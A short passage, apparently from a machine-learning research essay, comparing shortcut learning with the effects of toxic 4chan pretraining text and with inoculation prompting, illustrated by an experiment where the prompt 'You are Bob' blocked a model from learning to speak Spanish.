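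The comparison with shortcuts is weakest for toxic pretraining text. 4chan posts don't give a model an easier way to answer questions it learns to answer from other text, as a shortcut would. A moderate amount of 4chan text improved the general knowledge of Li and colleagues' models, so there was no sign of the competition that makes early shortcuts harmful.

Inoculation is closer to the shortcut experiments, but it relies on features that pretraining has already formed. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by first teaching a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" was then about as effective at preventing the model from learning to speak Spanish as a prompt that described the trait directly. A randomly initialized network can't interpret such a prompt, so labelling the shortcut would not protect the network until it had learned what the label meant.
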